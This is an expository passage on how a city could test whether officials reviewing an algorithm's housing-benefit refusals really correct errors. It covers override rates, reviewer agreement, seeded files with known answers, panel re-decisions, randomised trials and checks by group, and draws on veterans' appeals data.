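The *override rate* is the easiest measure to collect, but it does not show whether the review corrects errors. In the housing example, the official grants 955 of the 3,100 refused claims, or 31%. An official who granted 31% of them at random would have the same override rate.

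| | Override rate | Wrongful refusals corrected | Correct refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official decides each case carefully | 31% | 595 of 700 | 360 of 2,400 |
| Official grants claims at random | 31% | 216 of 700 | 739 of 2,400 |

A very low override rate is more informative. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes isn't reviewing it. An agency can draw that conclusion only if it has measured the machine's error rate separately. A target for overrides would be worse than no target, because the official could meet it by granting claims at random.

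Time per case can expose a sham, as it did at Cigna, but a long time doesn't prove a careful review.

Agreement between reviewers is more useful. Suppose two officials decide the same claims separately, and each errs independently with probability $e$. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability

$$d = 2e(1-e).$$

If two officials each err on 15% of claims, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 25.5% of claims. The city can then calculate the error rate from the disagreement rate without knowing the right answer to any claim. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they will disagree on only about 18% of claims, and the same calculation will give an error rate of 10% instead of 15%. For example, two officials who never open letters will make the same mistake about the man with the redundancy payment, and it won't show up as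 a disagreement.

Reversal on appeal provides an outside judgment, but only on cases that someone appeals. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, where human judges decide disputes over veterans' benefits, shows how misleading this measure can be. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, says the Board reported 94% accuracy for 2018, when it raised its output by 62%. Yet *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a report from the congressional auditors at GAO, found that over three recent years, the court above the Board sent back about 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed.

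Those two figures can both be true. If veterans appealed 5% of all decisions and the court returned 80% of those, 4% of the Board's decisions would come back. The court also often returned a decision because the Board had explained it badly, which doesn't mean the veteran should have won. Neither figure shows how many of the veterans who never appealed should have received a benefit.

### Planting files with known answers

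The city can test this more directly by giving the official *seeded cases*, files whose right answer it already knows. One could be a copy of the redundancy claim with a new name, new amounts and a differently worded letter. The share of deserving claims she grants is her *detection rate*, which is 85% in the housing example.

To estimate a detection rate $p$ to within a margin $m$, with 95% confidence, the city needs about

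$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

seeded cases. The city doesn't know $p$ in advance, so it should use 0.5, which gives the largest $n$. For a margin of 10 percentage points, that is 96 cases. If the detection rate turns out to be 85%, the margin shrinks to about seven points.

A city with little time could start with 60 deserving claims. If the official misses a share $q$ of deserving claims, the chance that she misses none of the 60 is $(1-q)^{60}$, which falls to 5% when $q$ is about 0.049. So if she misses none, the city can be fairly confident that her miss rate is below about 5%. A miss rate of 4.9% could still leave 34 of the 700 wrongly refused claimants without their benefit.

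The city also needs seeded claims that should be refused, since an official who granted everything would have a perfect detection rate. Testing 96 of each kind takes 144 hours at 45 minutes a file, or about a tenth of one official's working year. If four officials share the files, each gets 24 claims that should be granted, and the margin of error for each official is 20 percentage points. That is too wide to rank the officials, so the test can only measure the office as a whole.

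The choice of files matters as much as their number. If every seeded claim depends on a letter, the test covers only one kind of mistake. Past refusals that an appeal body overturned are realistic, but they include only mistakes that somebody noticed. Files on which all experts agree also tend to be easier than the ones that cause trouble, so the detection rate may overstate how well the official finds mistakes.

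Testing staff secretly is open to objection, so the city should tell officials that test files exist without identifying them, much as the Houston firearms laboratory mixes made-up cases into its examiners' work. It should use invented or closed claims, so that nobody's rent depends on the result, and remove personal details from any real documents. Testing 192 files delays 192 real reviews unless the city pays for extra time. Managers shouldn't discipline anyone over a handful of missed files, but should use those files for training. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases in which the machine is known to be wrong, and making sure that overriding it doesn't harm their careers.

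Courts can't test review with invented cases as easily. A tribunal that decides on paper could review invented files, but a fake hearing would need actors posing as parties and witnesses, and would deceive a judge in open court. Judges could instead decide mock cases in a training session, but they would know they were being tested and would probably take more care than usual, so the results would be closer to their best work than to their ordinary work.

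### Deciding a random sample again

In a second test, the city draws a random sample of real claims whose refusal the official confirmed, and a separate panel decides them again without knowing the outcome. The panel can concentrate on refusals because decoy cases can reveal wrongful grants. Unlike decoy cases, this test can help claimants, because the city can pay anyone whose claim the panel grants.

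The panel will make mistakes too. If three officials each err independently 15% of the time, their majority decision will be wrong in about 6% of cases. The first official confirmed 2,145 refusals, of which 105 were wrong, so a sample of 300 would contain about 15 wrongful refusals. The panel would catch about 14 of them, but would also reject about 17 of the 285 correct refusals.

If the city counted all 31 disagreements as the official's mistakes, it would put her share of wrong confirmations at 10%, twice the true figure. It can correct for this if it knows how often the panel errs. Let $f$ be the share of refusals that the panel rejects and $c$ the panel's error rate, assuming it is the same for deserving and undeserving claims. The share that are really wrong is then

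$$\frac{f-c}{1-2c}.$$

With $f = 0.104$ and $c = 0.061$, this gives about 5%, which is correct. Seeded cases can provide the value of $c$. Giving the panel more time than the official had, and letting it phone employers, would reduce $c$ and make the correction less important. However, if three people each read 300 files at 45 minutes per file, the test would take 675 hours in total, nearly half of an official's working year.

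This testing works only when a claim has a right answer. According to GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002), the US Department of Veterans Affairs has acknowledged that equally competent officials could reach different decisions on the same evidence. If a panel splits two to one on whether a veteran's back pain is disabling, it would be unfair to call the first official wrong. The city should record such claims as contested and report how often officials disagree about them, because a claimant has reason to worry if the outcome depends mostly on which official decides the claim. It can still count mistakes such as an unread document or a misapplied income limit as errors.

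### Showing the answer to some reviewers and not others

Neither test shows whether hiding the program's answer improves decisions. To find out, the city has to show the answer in some files and hide it in others at random, as the Dane County trial did with judges. The city should randomise files instead of officials, because one unusually careful official out of only four could determine the result.

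The trial also needs a way to tell right decisions from wrong ones. Grimon and Mills used hospital records, which didn't depend on the social workers' own opinions. Tax records that arrive after the end of the year might provide a similar check for some housing claims.

Suppose hiding the program's answer raises the detection rate from 72% to 85%, roughly the effect that the Dane County figures implied for the housing office. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference that large, the city needs about 160 deserving claims in each group. Only 23% of the program's refusals are wrong, so a test using real refusals would need about 1,400 of them, and a panel of three would spend more than 3,000 hours identifying the wrong ones. A test using seeded cases would need 320 files and 240 hours, plus some undeserving claims to check for wrongful grants.

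Officials would recognise the seeded files if only those displayed the program's answer, so some real files have to display it too. The claimants in those real files might get a worse review. The city could protect them by having a colleague who hasn't seen the answer decide any refusal again before it becomes final. As in Dane County, an official may also learn the pattern of the program's answers from the files that display them and apply it to the rest.

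This test is worth running because showing the score helped in the child protection trial. But that score summarised a family's history, which the team would otherwise have had only minutes to look up, and it didn't propose a decision. Notes from the discussions suggest that the score also drew workers' attention to information it didn't include, such as recent changes in the family. A housing official who is shown only the word "refused" is unlikely to be prompted to look for such information.

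### Checks by group

The city should also compare the results for different groups of claimants. In an experiment by the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), human resources and banking professionals followed a discriminatory AI as readily as one designed to be fair. Reviewers who did the same would leave the program's discrimination in place.

The city needs more files to compare groups of claimants with the same precision. If it divides its 96 deserving seeded claims equally between young men and pensioners, it can estimate the gap between the detection rates for the two groups only to within 20 points. That would be enough to notice the 34-point gap in the earlier example of selective adherence, but narrowing the margin to 10 points would take four times as many files.

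The city can make better use of the same hours by testing officials with matched files. It can write two versions of a claim that differ only in the claimant's name or age, where the rules treat both claimants alike, and assign the versions to officials at random. If officials grant one version more often than the other, by more than chance would explain, they are treating the groups differently. The test works even for contested claims, because identical evidence should lead to the same decision, whether or not the city knows which decision is right.

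### Who has published results

No court, tribunal or benefits agency appears to have published how often its reviewers catch an algorithm's wrongful refusals. *Beyond accuracy* (November 2026), a study of AI in public services, tested how a system could send uncertain outputs to human reviewers. It didn't observe what reviewers did with those outputs, and lists this as future work.

Agencies have mostly had checklists to work with. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a detailed template for documenting who oversees a system, how, and whether the arrangement is workable. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, explain why documentation may not be enough. An auditor can confirm on a checklist that officials know about automation bias without learning whether they catch any mistakes. Tests can establish this, but they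 need specialists, and nobody has settled how often to repeat them after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and testing where the result is unclear. When a refusal can leave someone without a home, going straight to the test seems worth a tenth of one official's time.

The closest thing to a published test involves no algorithm. For nearly 15 years, lawyers at the Board of Veterans' Appeals read a random 5–10% of judges' draft decisions and wrote to the judge about any legal errors they found, so that the judge could correct them before the decision went out. In *Quality review of mass adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) used records of almost 600,000 decisions to compare the reviewed ones with the rest. The review made no appreciable difference to appeals or reversals, although courts should have reversed the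 reviewed decisions less often if the lawyers had been catching the mistakes that mattered.

Internal records suggested that this was because the programme also produced the Board's accuracy rate, and the goal of a high rate conflicted with correcting errors. Presumably, every error the lawyers recorded made the Board look worse. GAO's auditors later couldn't verify the published rate for two of the four years they examined. They also recommended that the Board study whether its judges decide similar cases consistently, but the Board refused, citing judicial independence. Pressuring judges to reach particular results would threaten their independence, but publishing a Board-wide average would put little pressure on any one judge.

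A housing office that set its own detection target would face the same temptation as the Board, because it could meet the target by seeding cases with errors that are easy to spot. An outside auditor should therefore choose the seeded cases and publish the results, including the kinds of error officials missed.
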